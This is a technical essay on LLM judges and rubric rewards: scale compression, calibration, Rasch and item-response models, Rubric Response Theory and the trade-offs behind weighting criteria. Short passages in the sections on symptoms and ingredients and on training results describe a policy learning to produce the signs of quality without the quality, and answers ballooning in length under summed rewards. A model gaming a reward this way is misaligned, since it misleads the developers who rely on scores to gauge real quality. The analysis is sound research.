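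Sunkavalli also tested whether LLM judges compress the scale. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is an artefact of sorting essays by an imperfect human score, because some essays land at the bottom or top only because humans happened to mark them too low or too high. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one human's marks and compared the LLMs' scores with the other human's. The compression remained on two of the four sets, disappeared on one and reversed on one.

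Compression alone does not make steps unequal, because a judge who halves every difference has only changed the unit. The reversal is harder to correct, because a correction that suits one kind of essay would make ratings of another kind worse.

### Correct order, wrong distances

Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 ratings by people with experience in the relevant occupation. On the nine-point scale, a score of 7 or more meant the work was usable without edits. Every configuration ordered pairs of answers better than chance, but the share of answers they called usable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the human raters. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned judge each ordered pairs with an accuracy of about 0.60, although their average scores were 4.4 points apart.

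These figures mainly concern the level of the scores, since a judge could be uniformly harsh and still have equal steps. Another of Lyu and Thompson's results concerns the gaps between scores. One fine-tuned judge ordered answers better when it was given all the answers to a task together, along with example ratings, than when it scored each alone (0.658 against 0.596). However, its scores then came close to being ranks. An answer's place among the five or so answers to its task accounted for 90.1% of the variation in scores within tasks, up from 69.4%. A one-point gap between such scores means little more than that one answer ranks just above the other, whether the two are almost equal in quality or far apart.

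### Scores bunched near the top

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues asked 12 judge models to rate preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, with a single score for overall quality. The most consistent judges gave their most common rating for an answer 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 10, some judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

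If those answers differed a lot in quality, the top scores each cover a wide range of quality, and equally spaced numbers undervalue the steps between them, as with the generous judge above. But the ratings alone can't rule out that most of the answers were good.

A finer scale separates more answers, but not always correctly. With five levels, the judge InternLM2.5 20B gave the preferred and rejected answers the same score in 69% of pairs. With ten levels, ties fell to 34%. The share of pairs it ordered correctly, according to GPT-4's preferences, rose by 17 percentage points, and the share it ordered incorrectly rose by 18. Llama 70B did better: its correct share rose by 11 points and its incorrect share by 4.

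### Choosing between 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if the scores are identical. Agreement between the average student and the average LLM was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The ranking of the scales differed by task, and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale.

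They also compared each LLM's scores across scales. If a judge had a fixed impression of each item and divided every scale evenly, its scores on two scales would match after rescaling. Average agreement across the LLMs was 0.958 for moral dilemmas but 0.740 on MT-Bench, where one small model reached only 0.479. Some of the mismatch may be random, since the judges ran at a setting where repeated ratings on the same scale would also differ. The reversed-numbering experiments in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* controlled for this by running each judge twice with the same numbering, and the numerals still had an effect.

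Newer reasoning models look better on simpler tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten of them rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. Across all prompts and scales, average ratings differed from the human ones by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. Changing the scale alone could shift a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points, but most of the instability came from the −3 to 3 scale, where judges probably treated 0 as "neutral". Without that scale, toxicity judges differed by 0.07 points on average. Ratings on the finer scales (0–1 and 0–100) were slightly closer to human ratings than those on the seven-point scales, whereas Li and colleagues found the best overall agreement on a 0–5 scale. Both differences are small, and neither study makes a strong case for using one scale everywhere.

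### Why agreement and ranking are not enough

LLM judges can agree with each other and rank answers correctly whether or not their ratings have equal steps. Two judges with the same uneven cut points will agree perfectly, and any increasing set of cut points keeps better answers from scoring below worse ones. Matching human ratings is a stronger result, but it shows that a judge's steps are equal only if the human raters' steps are equal.

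Equally spaced thresholds would be better evidence, but they would show less than a developer might think, because a logit measures only how consistently judges favour one rating over its neighbour. Judges may distinguish a tidy layout from a messy one more reliably than a safe dose from a dangerous one. The step in layout would then be larger in logits, even though few physicians would consider it the more important improvement.

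### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

One repair replaces the judge's single rating with an average over all the ratings it might have given, weighted by their probabilities:

S = Σ k · p(k)

If a judge assigns 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5, its average rating is 4.4. This average is the same every time and rarely produces ties. Girrbach and colleagues compared such averages with ordinary ten-point ratings on ten sets of answer pairs. Averaging raised accuracy from 0.74 to 0.80 for Phi-4 and from 0.76 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.64 for Qwen3 14B. When Qwen3 14B ranked longer lists of answers, its averages correlated slightly negatively with the reference ranking.

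The method assumes that the probabilities reflect real uncertainty, which they evidently did not for Qwen3 14B. It also assumes equal steps, because the formula treats k as a number. A judge that puts half its probability on 3 and half on 5 gives the same score as one that puts all of it on 4. Under the recoding 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 from the earlier example, the first would give 7 and the second 8. Girrbach and colleagues argue that rescaling and shifting the averages can fix calibration, but those operations don't change the relative sizes of the steps.

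### Calibrating on human labels

A developer can instead collect some human ratings and learn a correction. Sunkavalli tried three corrections using 100 human-scored essays. Shifting each judge's scores by a constant cut the typical error from 191 points to 160, and a straight-line correction cut it to 154, but neither can even out unequal steps. The third method replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile, which can even out unequal steps, but it overfitted the small sample and left an error of 178.

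*CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) presents a correction designed for small samples of human labels. It uses the judge's probability for each rating to predict the probability of each human label. Five parameters describe the judge's overconfidence, its constant offset, how far it stretches or compresses the scale, how widely its errors spread, and how much weight it should get relative to the overall distribution of labels. With 5 to 100 labels, the correction predicted star ratings of product reviews and the sentiment of video transcripts better than eight alternatives in 76 of 80 settings. Methods with many more parameters did better only with 500 to 2,000 labels.

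Wang and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the five-parameter correction cannot turn a higher reading into a lower prediction. This matters when labels are few, because two more flexible methods fitted on 20 labels reversed the order of some neighbouring ratings in 45 to 80% of fits. The full CORDIAL method, which blends in other calibrators, did so in at most 10%.

The five-parameter part assumes that the judge's ratings are a linear function of the human labels plus noise, so it can't correct a single oversized step. It also treats the human labels as equally spaced when measuring prediction error. Calibrating a judge this way makes its ratings resemble human ratings, so if physicians use a 1-to-5 scale unevenly, the corrected ratings will be uneven too.

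Correcting the average level of a judge's scores does not necessarily make its individual ratings accurate. Lyu and Thompson fitted flexible increasing curves to their judges' scores and removed almost all of the average error, but the best judge's scores still explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Only one worker rated each answer, so some of the remaining variation comes from the workers' own inconsistency.

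### Merging adjacent categories

*Rating the Raters* recommends merging levels whose thresholds are disordered. This assumes that the distinction between the merged levels carried no useful information, which is plausible when judges hardly use one of them. Merging leaves fewer steps but does not make the remaining ones equal.

Merging levels can also decide a close comparison. If a developer merges 2 and 3, answer B loses its only advantage over A, and A wins under every shared recoding. If the developer merges 4 and 5 instead, A's two top ratings count the same as B's 4s, and B wins under every shared recoding. The developer should therefore use evidence from the thresholds to choose which levels to merge, and should choose before seeing which answers the merge favours.

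### When one impression colours every rating

A halo effect occurs when a judge's overall impression influences its ratings of separate dimensions. An answer that reads well might get a higher accuracy rating than its facts deserve, and the good writing would then count twice in the sum. Psychologists have studied this in human raters since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920.

Sunkavalli tested for halo by fitting a Rasch model and checking whether a judge's leftover errors on different dimensions were still correlated. On the Brazilian essays, the average correlation was 0.26. An initial comparison suggested that LLMs showed at least as much halo as trained people, but when LLMs and people rated the same English essays on the same traits, no LLM showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The estimates depend heavily on the method used to fit the Rasch model, and Sunkavalli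 regards the comparison with people as unresolved.

There is better evidence that asking for all the ratings at once adds to the problem. When six of the cheaper LLMs scored each dimension in a separate call, the median correlation on the same essays fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore uses separate calls as its main setting. Separate calls cost more and can change severity. In *Rating the Raters*, MiniMax M2.5 became 0.63 logits less severe when it answered one item at a time.

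Separate calls did not remove the correlation entirely. The remaining correlation could be a halo effect, or it could be real, since people who organize an essay well may also argue well. A high correlation between two dimensions is therefore weak evidence that both measure the same quality.

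## When a sum measures a single quality

Adding verdicts is easiest to defend when they all measure the same quality. Each question on an arithmetic test measures arithmetic skill, so few people object to counting the correct answers. If the criteria in a rubric work this way, verdicts on accuracy and clarity are both noisy measurements of one underlying quality, and adding them doesn't trade one against the other. Psychometricians have worked out when the number of passes is the right summary of such measurements, and their result is the strongest argument for adding rubric scores.

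### Why a count can be enough

Let θ be the quality of an answer and bⱼ the difficulty of pass/fail criterion j. The basic Rasch model, which the many-facet version in the last section extends, gives the probability of a pass as

P(pass on j) = σ(θ − bⱼ) = exp(θ − bⱼ) / (1 + exp(θ − bⱼ))

The model also assumes local independence. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, define it, this means that the verdicts are independent of one another given the quality. We can therefore multiply the probabilities of the separate verdicts to get the probability of the whole pattern. With xⱼ = 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail,

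P(x | θ) = exp(θ Σxⱼ) × exp(−Σxⱼbⱼ) / Πⱼ(1 + exp(θ − bⱼ))

The verdicts and the quality θ appear together only in the first factor, which contains the number of passes, Σxⱼ. The second factor depends on which criteria the answer passed, but not on θ, and the denominator is the same for every pattern of verdicts. Once we know how many criteria an answer passed, knowing which ones gives no further information about its quality, so statisticians call the count a sufficient statistic.

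Suppose three criteria in a Rasch model have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. One answer passes the two easier criteria and another passes the two harder ones. The first pattern is about 7.4 times as likely as the second at every level of quality, so knowing which two criteria an answer passed doesn't favour one level over another. Passing the hardest criterion is evidence of higher quality, but failing the easiest exactly offsets it.

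The count ranks answers in the right order, but each additional pass doesn't represent the same increase in the quality θ. With seven equally difficult criteria, the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is the log odds of the pass rate, which rises by 0.58 logits between three and four passes and by 0.88 between five and six. GRPO uses the gaps between rewards, so training on the count and training on the estimate would lead to somewhat different updates even though they rank answers identically.

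Conversely, Fischer derived the Rasch model from the requirement that the count be sufficient, together with a few standard assumptions such as local independence, as Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) describe in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*. A developer who claims that the count contains all the information about quality is therefore committed to that model, including its assumption that every criterion separates good answers from bad ones equally sharply.

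### Weaker conditions for ranking

Using the sum only to rank answers requires weaker assumptions. Grayson proved in 1988 that three are sufficient for pass/fail items: a single underlying quality, local independence, and pass probabilities that never fall as quality rises. Answers with more passes then have higher quality on average, although individual pairs can still be ranked in the wrong order.

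The guarantee is weaker for ratings with several levels. *A note on stochastic ordering of the latent trait* (Ark and Bergsma, 2010) reports that most well-known models for such ratings do not imply that the total puts people in the right order, though many imply a weaker version of this property. The partial credit model, a Rasch model for rating scales, does imply the full property.

Grayson's result also applies to the unweighted count of criteria passed, but it can fail when the criteria are weighted. Suppose a two-point criterion barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones, while a one-point criterion distinguishes them sharply. An answer that passes only the two-point criterion then outscores one that passes only the one-point criterion, even though the second answer is probably better.

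Psychometricians disagree about how reassuring these results are. McNeish and Wolf argued for replacing sums with estimates from a fitted statistical model, while Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, defended sums. Robert Mislevy wrote that sum scores draw on an intuition that more good things are better, which people share with "apes, frogs, and guppies". In reply, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, agreed that researchers should often first show that an item response model (the family that includes the Rasch model) fits their data. They also conceded that these models usually fit poorly when researchers test the assumptions seriously. But they argued that a sum can still be useful without such a model if it predicts something that matters. A developer could defend a rubric total this way if it predicts, for example, which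 answers physicians would be willing to send to a patient.

### When some criteria reveal more than others

The two-parameter model drops the assumption that all criteria are equally sharp:

P(pass on j) = σ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))

The new parameter aⱼ, the criterion's discrimination, measures how steeply the chance of passing rises with quality. Rearranging the probability of a pattern as before gives exp(θ Σaⱼxⱼ) as the only factor that contains both the verdicts and θ, so the sufficient statistic is now the weighted sum Σaⱼxⱼ.

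These weights measure how informative a criterion is, not how important it is, so they don't justify weighting a rubric by importance. In the bicarbonate rubric, suppose that weak answers often state the right dose because 150 mEq is easy to guess. The dose criterion might then have a discrimination of 0.5. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first is harder to guess, so that criterion might have a discrimination of 2. One more logit of quality would multiply the odds of passing the dose criterion by 1.6 and the odds of passing the explanation criterion by 7.4.

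The best estimate of quality therefore gives the explanation four times the weight of the dose, whereas Gunjal and colleagues gave the dose a weight of 1.0 and the explanation 0.7. These weights are compatible, because a physician can think that the dose matters more to the patient and that the explanation is better evidence of whether the rest of the answer is sound.

Local independence can also fail. Two criteria that check the same fact will pass or fail together at any given level of quality, so the model counts the same evidence twice. A judge's halo effect creates a similar dependence between unrelated criteria.

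### Symptoms and ingredients

All of this assumes that quality produces the verdicts. Social scientists call such a model reflective, because the indicators reflect something that exists independently of them. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, use melancholia as an example, with depressed mood, tiredness and disturbed sleep as its symptoms. Each indicator yᵢ depends on the underlying state η, plus an error:

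yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

In a formative model the causation runs the other way, and the indicators are ingredients. Avila and colleagues' example is life stress, with indicators such as losing a job, getting divorced and a death in the family. These events produce the stress:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

The last term, ζ, stands for causes that are not on the list.

Symptoms of one condition should correlate, and removing one from a long list makes the measurement less precise without changing what it measures. Ingredients, such as divorce and bereavement in a measure of stress, need not correlate, and removing one changes what the list measures.

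Adding suits symptoms, which all reflect the same quality, because their errors tend to cancel out. Avila and colleagues found no agreement on how to combine ingredients, which together make up the quality. Good scores on several ingredients can hide a bad score on another. Adding also discards information, since three five-point ratings can form 125 patterns but only 13 totals. Under the Rasch model, the lost detail adds no information about the quality beyond the total. With ingredients, though, an unsafe answer and a badly written one may get the same total.

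The weights of symptoms and ingredients also come from different sources. Researchers estimate a symptom's discrimination from data. Some experts in Avila and colleagues' review hold that data analysis can't settle the weights of ingredients, which should depend on what the researchers want the measure to do. Others would set those weights by asking the people affected for their preferences.

Correlations alone can't show which model applies, since halo effects can make criteria correlate even if they measure different qualities. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, adds that a reflective model can fit the data well even when it is wrong. A better test for a rubric is to imagine editing the answer so that it passes one more criterion and nothing else changes. The criterion is an ingredient if the edit makes the answer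 better, and a symptom if the edit only makes it look like a better author wrote it.

### A clinical rubric and a writing rubric

In the HealthBench example about the hemophilia patient with a joint bleed, adding "call an ambulance now", fluid resuscitation, or the dosing for factor replacement improves an answer that lacks it, whatever else the answer contains. As a description of this answer, the rubric lists separate parts of its quality, so the emergency criterion can't be dropped on the grounds that the others measure the same thing.

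The same verdicts can be treated as symptoms of how much medicine the model knows. A model that knows more will tend to pass more criteria across thousands of conversations, so a benchmark total may be a reasonable estimate of its knowledge. That estimate can be accurate even if the total for a single conversation is a poor guide to whether the model's answer there is safe.

A rubric for student essays might cover organization, vocabulary range, sentence variety and spelling. An exam is usually meant to estimate how well the student writes, and a skilled writer tends to do well on all four. If a friend corrects the spelling, the essay improves a little but the student's skill stays the same. Leaving out sentence variety would probably make the estimate somewhat less precise but change little else. The reflective model fits this rubric fairly well.

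The single-quality model fits less well if the rubric also has a criterion for answering the assigned question. A skilled writer can produce a fluent essay on the wrong topic, and removing that criterion would change what the rubric measures. *JudgmentBench* (2026) raises the problem, for both models, that quality may not divide neatly into a fixed list of criteria when people dispute what makes a complex piece of work good.

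Most rubrics probably mix the two kinds, partly because their writers aim for coverage rather than a single scale. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics defines criteria as mutually independent units. The annotators in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) had to write criteria that do not overlap and that together cover every aspect of a perfect response. These rules suit a list of separate ingredients, whereas a test of one skill, such as arithmetic, doesn't have to include every possible problem.

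*Autorubric* requires each criterion to measure a single construct. A rubric can meet this requirement even if every criterion measures a different construct, so the requirement does not guarantee that the rubric is reflective. Rubric writers include both things the user needs and signs of competence. In the bicarbonate rubric, the dose is an ingredient. Applying the right formula is partly an ingredient, because the reader can check it, and partly a sign that the dose was not a guess.

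The distinction between ingredients and symptoms matters most in training. Raising an ingredient improves the answer, but a policy may learn to produce a symptom directly, without the quality that used to cause it. The verdict on that symptom is then no longer good evidence of the quality.

### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, built a reward on the assumption that all the criteria reflect one quality. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), estimates the quality that best explains an answer's whole pattern of verdicts and uses that estimate as the reward. The probability of a pass is

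P(pass on j) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Here z is the answer's quality and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shaped curve much like σ.

Test designers can estimate difficulty and discrimination from thousands of people's answers to the same questions. A rubric criterion often belongs to a single prompt, and the policy writes only eight answers to that prompt at a time. RRT therefore trains a small neural network to predict aⱼ and bⱼ from the text of the prompt and the criterion. At each training step, RRT holds these predictions fixed and finds the most probable z for each answer, under a bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. GRPO uses these z values as rewards. RRT then holds the z values fixed and adjusts the network so its predictions better fit the latest verdicts.

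With the logistic curve σ, this procedure would rank answers by Σaⱼxⱼ, as in the two-parameter model. With Φ, difficulty also affects the ranking, because surprising verdicts get more weight. A pass that had a 10% chance pulls on the estimate nine times as strongly as a fail on the same criterion would.

In the earlier example, three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and each has a discrimination of 1. An answer that fails only the hardest criterion gets a reward of 0.34, and one that fails only the easiest gets 0.25. An answer that passes only the hardest gets −0.25, and one that passes only the easiest gets −0.34. A simple count of passes would give both answers in each pair the same score.

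### The proof that no fixed points are always best

Yazdani and colleagues also ask which weights would make a sum most sensitive to small differences in quality. They measure sensitivity by a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared rate at which the expected total rises with quality, divided by the variance of the total. When verdicts are independent given quality, the best weight for a criterion is the rate at which its pass probability rises, divided by the variance of its verdict:

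wⱼ ∝ aⱼφ(uⱼ) / [Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)], with uⱼ = aⱼ(z − bⱼ)

Here φ is the normal density and Pⱼ is the chance of a pass. The expression contains z, so the best weights depend on how good the answer is. For two criteria with a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of −1 and 1, the harder one should get about 1.5 times the weight of the easier one when z = −1. When z = 1, the easier one should get about 1.5 times the weight of the harder one.

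If two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed points are optimal at every quality level. Fixed points would be optimal only if the ratio of the two best weights stayed constant as quality z changed. For very good answers, the best weight approaches aⱼ²(z − bⱼ), so a constant ratio requires equal difficulties (b₁ = b₂) and must equal a₁²/a₂². When z equals the shared difficulty, however, the ratio is a₁/a₂. The two values agree only if the discriminations are also equal (a₁ = a₂).

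The theorem depends on the choice of Φ. With σ, the pass probability rises at the rate aⱼPⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) and the variance cancels, so the best weight is aⱼ at every level of quality. The curves fit Yazdani and colleagues' data about equally well. They measured how often the fitted model gives a passing verdict a higher probability than a failing one; guessing would give 50%. The figure was 87.1% with Φ, 86.3% with σ and 87.2% with a third curve. The proof is correct, but developers who add scores could accept all its other assumptions, choose σ and keep fixed weights.

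### Evidence for one quality per rubric

The more basic assumption is that the criteria in each rubric all measure one quality. Yazdani and colleagues tested this on 48 answers per prompt and found that a single fitted quality explained 73 to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. Most of the remaining dependence was between criteria with similar wording, which probably overlap.

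However, there was little dependence to explain, since the average correlation between two criteria ranged from 0.04 on the medical prompts to 0.12 on one of the science datasets. When the researchers split each rubric at random and ranked the same answers with each half, the two rankings agreed only weakly. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.12 and 0.27 for summed points and between 0.25 and 0.28 for RRT. Without ties, a τ of 0.27 means that the halves agree on the order of about 64% of pairs of answers.

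Weak correlations between criteria don't refute the single-quality model. They can occur when each criterion only weakly reflects that quality, and one policy's answers to the same prompt may not differ much in quality. But criteria that measure mostly unrelated components would produce similarly weak correlations.

In another test, the researchers hid one verdict and predicted it from the others, using either RRT or a plain average. RRT predicted verdicts better across all criteria together (79.5% against 69.3% on the same kind of measure) because it accounts for how hard each criterion is. For predicting which answers pass a given criterion, both methods reached 65.8%.

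### Training results

The main experiment used Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, GPT-5.5 as the judge, and four datasets, one medical, two scientific and one with human-written rubrics in five domains. Ordinary GRPO on summed points raised the average share of criteria passed from 71.0% to 73.4%, while RRT raised it to 75.1%. Scoring the answers with the original weights gave RRT the same 1.7-point lead. On the medical prompts and one of the science datasets, RRT led by 2.8 to 5.6 points on every group of criteria that the untrained policy failed at least a quarter of the time.

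The gain didn't carry over to the other two policies. RRT scored 0.2 points lower than summing with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had only one training run, so the experiment can't show how much of a 1.7-point difference would remain if training were repeated. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between training runs.

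Both measures of success are sums of verdicts, so the results suggest at most that an estimate of quality can be a better training signal for passing criteria. A secondary finding favours RRT more clearly. With Qwen3.5-2B, the typical answer became 134% longer under summing but only 22% longer under RRT, for almost the same score.

RRT can also reduce the number of criteria that need judging. It estimates how informative each remaining criterion would be about the current answers and sends the most informative one to the judge next, much as adaptive exams choose questions. With half of the criteria judged, the policy's average scores were within 0.1 points of those from summing the full rubric. On the medical prompts and one science dataset, judge requests fell by 49% and each training step took 24 to 29% less time. When ordinary GRPO used a random half of the criteria, its average share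 of criteria passed fell by 2.3 points.

Judge errors that affect every criterion remain a problem. In simulations where errors were concentrated on 30% of the criteria, a version of RRT kept the training signal closer to the error-free signal than a simple count did. It did slightly worse than the count when the judge was too lenient toward long answers, a bias that raises many verdicts together, just as real quality would.

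### A critical criterion that separates answers poorly

A more fundamental objection to using discrimination as a weight is that a single-quality model counts a failure only as evidence about the answer's quality. Telling a bleeding patient to wait until morning is a serious fault even if it is only weak evidence that the answer is poor overall, because the harm doesn't depend on how good the rest of the answer is.

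If strong and weak answers to the hemophilia question are almost equally likely to mention emergency help, that criterion might have a discrimination of 0.2, compared with 2 for the exact dosing criterion. The two-parameter model would then give it a tenth of the weight of exact dosing, although mentioning emergency help may matter most to the patient.

In RRT's defense, Φ gives surprising failures more weight, so failing a criterion that nearly every answer passes would count heavily if the criterion also has high discrimination. At a pass probability of 95%, failing a criterion with a discrimination of 0.1 has a tenth of the effect of failing one with a discrimination of 1.

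Selective judging makes the problem worse. If two criteria discriminate equally well, one that 99% of answers pass provides about a ninth as much information as one that half of them pass. A method that judges the most informative criteria first will tend to skip the first kind, and so may miss the rare dangerous answer.

Yazdani and colleagues restrict their method to rubrics whose criteria all indicate a shared target, and they suggest that using several quality targets could accommodate rubrics with explicit trade-offs. A developer should judge every answer on a critical criterion, even if it reveals little about general quality, and set the consequence of failing it separately from the quality estimate. Poor discrimination is a good reason to give less weight to a criterion that only reflects quality, but not a reason to drop one that is part of what quality means.

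Clinical examiners already do something similar. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* reports on training in Nigeria on fitting hormonal contraceptive devices, where examiners used a 62-step checklist. To pass, trainees needed at least 80% of the ordinary steps and all of the critical ones. A trainee who missed one critical step failed the station even if the other 61 steps were correct, and could try again after further training.

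## Trading one dimension against another

When the dimensions of a rubric are separate ingredients of quality, a weighted sum determines how much of one makes up for a shortage of another. With equal weights, one extra point of clarity offsets one lost point of accuracy. If accuracy has a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1, offsetting that lost point takes two extra points of clarity. In general, it takes wⱼ/wₖ extra points on dimension k to offset one lost point on dimension j, which is why the textbook chapter *Multi-Criteria Decision Problems* calculates trade-offs from the ratios of the weights.

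A weight is therefore an exchange rate. In the running example, answer A has ratings of 2 for accuracy, 5 for completeness and 5 for clarity, and answer B has 4, 4 and 3. If accuracy has weight w and the other two dimensions have weight 1, then

A − B = 3 − 2w

A has the higher total if w, the weight on accuracy relative to the other dimensions, is below 1.5, and B does if w is above 1.5. Anyone who ranks A first because of its equally weighted total is therefore assuming that a point of accuracy is worth less than 1.5 points on the other dimensions.

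### Why importance is not enough

A developer who sets weights by asking how important each dimension is will not learn how many points of clarity make up for a point of accuracy. A physician who calls accuracy the most important dimension may mean that errors do the most harm, that accuracy is the first thing to check, or that nobody should ever send a patient an inaccurate answer. The developer cannot derive that number from any of these meanings.

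The rate also depends on how long each scale is. Suppose the developer starts rating clarity from 1 to 9, so that an old 3 becomes a 5 and an old 5 becomes a 9. Clarity is as important as before, but with equal weights A now leads by 16 to 13 instead of 12 to 11, because the same improvement in the writing makes up for twice as large a loss of accuracy. To restore the old rate, the developer would have to halve the weight on clarity. In *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, Parnell and Trainor (2009) write that "there is no mathematical definition of importance weights".

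### Building a common unit from comparisons

Exchange rates between dimensions can come from people's comparisons of whole answers. The economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey in 1964, independently worked out when a sum of scores, one per dimension, can reproduce such comparisons. The standard treatment of their theory, additive conjoint measurement, is a 1971 book by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky.

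The theory starts with an ordering of whole answers and looks for three functions, one per dimension, such that answer x is at least as good as answer y exactly when

v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) ≥ v₁(y₁) + v₂(y₂) + v₃(y₃)

Each function captures both the spacing of the levels on its dimension and the dimension's weight. Morton (2017) explains in *Multiattribute value elicitation* that no function of any form can represent an ordering of answers unless the ordering is transitive and complete, meaning that any two answers can be compared.

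A sum also requires preferential independence, which means that when two answers are equal on some dimensions, their ranking must not depend on their shared levels on those dimensions. For example, if two answers are equally clear, which one ranks higher must not depend on how clear they are. When at least three dimensions matter, this condition and some technical assumptions are enough for an additive function to represent the ranking.

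With only two dimensions, independence is too weak, and the ordering must also satisfy double cancellation. Suppose that raising clarity from 1 to 3 makes up for lowering accuracy from 3 to 2, and that raising clarity from 3 to 5 makes up for lowering accuracy from 4 to 3. Then raising clarity from 1 to 5 must make up for lowering accuracy from 4 to 2. It is easy to see why a sum requires this. With v₁ for accuracy and v₂ for clarity, the two assumptions are

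v₁(2) + v₂(3) ≥ v₁(3) + v₂(1)
v₁(3) + v₂(5) ≥ v₁(4) + v₂(3)

Adding the inequalities and cancelling v₁(3) and v₂(3) gives v₁(2) + v₂(5) ≥ v₁(4) + v₂(1). Morton uses a closely related condition, the Reidemeister condition, which applies to pairs of equally good options. Proving that such a condition is sufficient is much harder than proving it necessary.

The two main technical assumptions are solvability and the Archimedean condition. Solvability requires that some level on one dimension exactly offsets a given change on another. The Archimedean condition requires that enough small steps add up to any large difference, so no fault can be infinitely worse than another.

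If all of this holds, comparisons of whole answers are enough to construct equal steps. We assume for now that accuracy can vary continuously, and we hold completeness fixed. We start with an answer that has accuracy a₀ and clarity 5, and find the accuracy a₁ that makes an answer with clarity 3 equally good. We then start from accuracy a₁ and clarity 5, find a₂ the same way, and continue. The steps from a₀ to a₁ and from a₁ to a₂ are worth the same, because each is worth as much as the improvement in clarity from 3 to 5.

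The only judgments were whether one answer was better than another or just as good, yet they yield an interval scale for accuracy in units of clarity. The three functions are unique, except that one can multiply all of them by the same positive number and add a separate constant to each. This partly answers Michell's objection that psychologists assume equal intervals without evidence, because people's comparisons can violate the conditions and so provide evidence against the sum.

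Five-point ratings do not satisfy solvability, because a change on one dimension may have no rating on another that exactly offsets it. Without solvability, independence and double cancellation do not guarantee that an additive function exists. If one does exist, the ordering may not fully determine its values. For example, a preference for B over A shows only that w is above 1.5. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when an ordering over finitely many levels determines the values as precisely as in the continuous case.

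An LLM judge that rates each dimension separately doesn't provide the data this theory requires. A developer would have to ask physicians to choose between whole answers whose ratings differ in various ways, then look for values that reproduce those choices. The resulting exchange rates would be only as good as the physicians' judgment.

### Citations that help only when the claims are true

Some pairs of criteria have no exchange rate. Suppose a rubric has one criterion for true claims and another for citing sources. Citations make a true answer better because the reader can check it, but they may make a false answer worse by making it seem more credible. No choice of weights lets a sum fit both judgments, because a sum gives citations the same value whether the answer is true or false. A sum would also fail if citations added nothing to a false answer.

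A milder dependence is harder to notice. If citations improve a false answer a little and a true answer a lot, more citations are always better. But a gain in clarity might be worth more than added citations in a false answer and less in a true one. The exchange rate between citations and clarity then depends on accuracy, so a fixed weight will be wrong for one kind of answer or the other.

Morton gives the example of a house buyer who values extra space only if the house is cheap enough to leave money for parties. In an expensive house, the space just means more cleaning. In health economics, analysts multiply the length of a life by a factor for its quality instead of adding the two because, Morton argues, a life extension of zero duration has no value, however good the health. If all the factors were positive, a sum could still work, since the sum of their logarithms ranks options in the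 same order as their product. But zero has no logarithm, so this conversion fails when a factor can be zero. The same problem arises with citations, which have no value if the claims are false.

Preferential independence is different from statistical independence. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, points out that cars with nicer interiors tend to cost more, yet most people want a nice interior at any price and a low price with any interior. Adding scores for price and interior is fine despite the correlation. Conversely, a restaurant's kitchen and wine cellar operate independently, but many diners can't choose a wine until they have chosen a main dish. A low correlation between two criteria is therefore no evidence that adding them is safe.

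The manual advises watching for assessors who can't score one criterion without knowing the score on another. If the criteria overlap in meaning, it recommends merging them. A rubric writer could similarly replace the separate citation criterion with "supports its true claims with sources", so a false answer would get no credit for its references.

### Dimensions as voters

If nobody has compared whole answers and the ratings give only an order on each dimension, we can treat each dimension as a voter who ranks the answers and look for a fair way to combine the rankings. Morreau recounts that Arrow and Raynaud did this for industrial decisions in 1986, and that Samir Okasha did it for scientific theories in 2011, with criteria such as simplicity and fit to the data as the voters.

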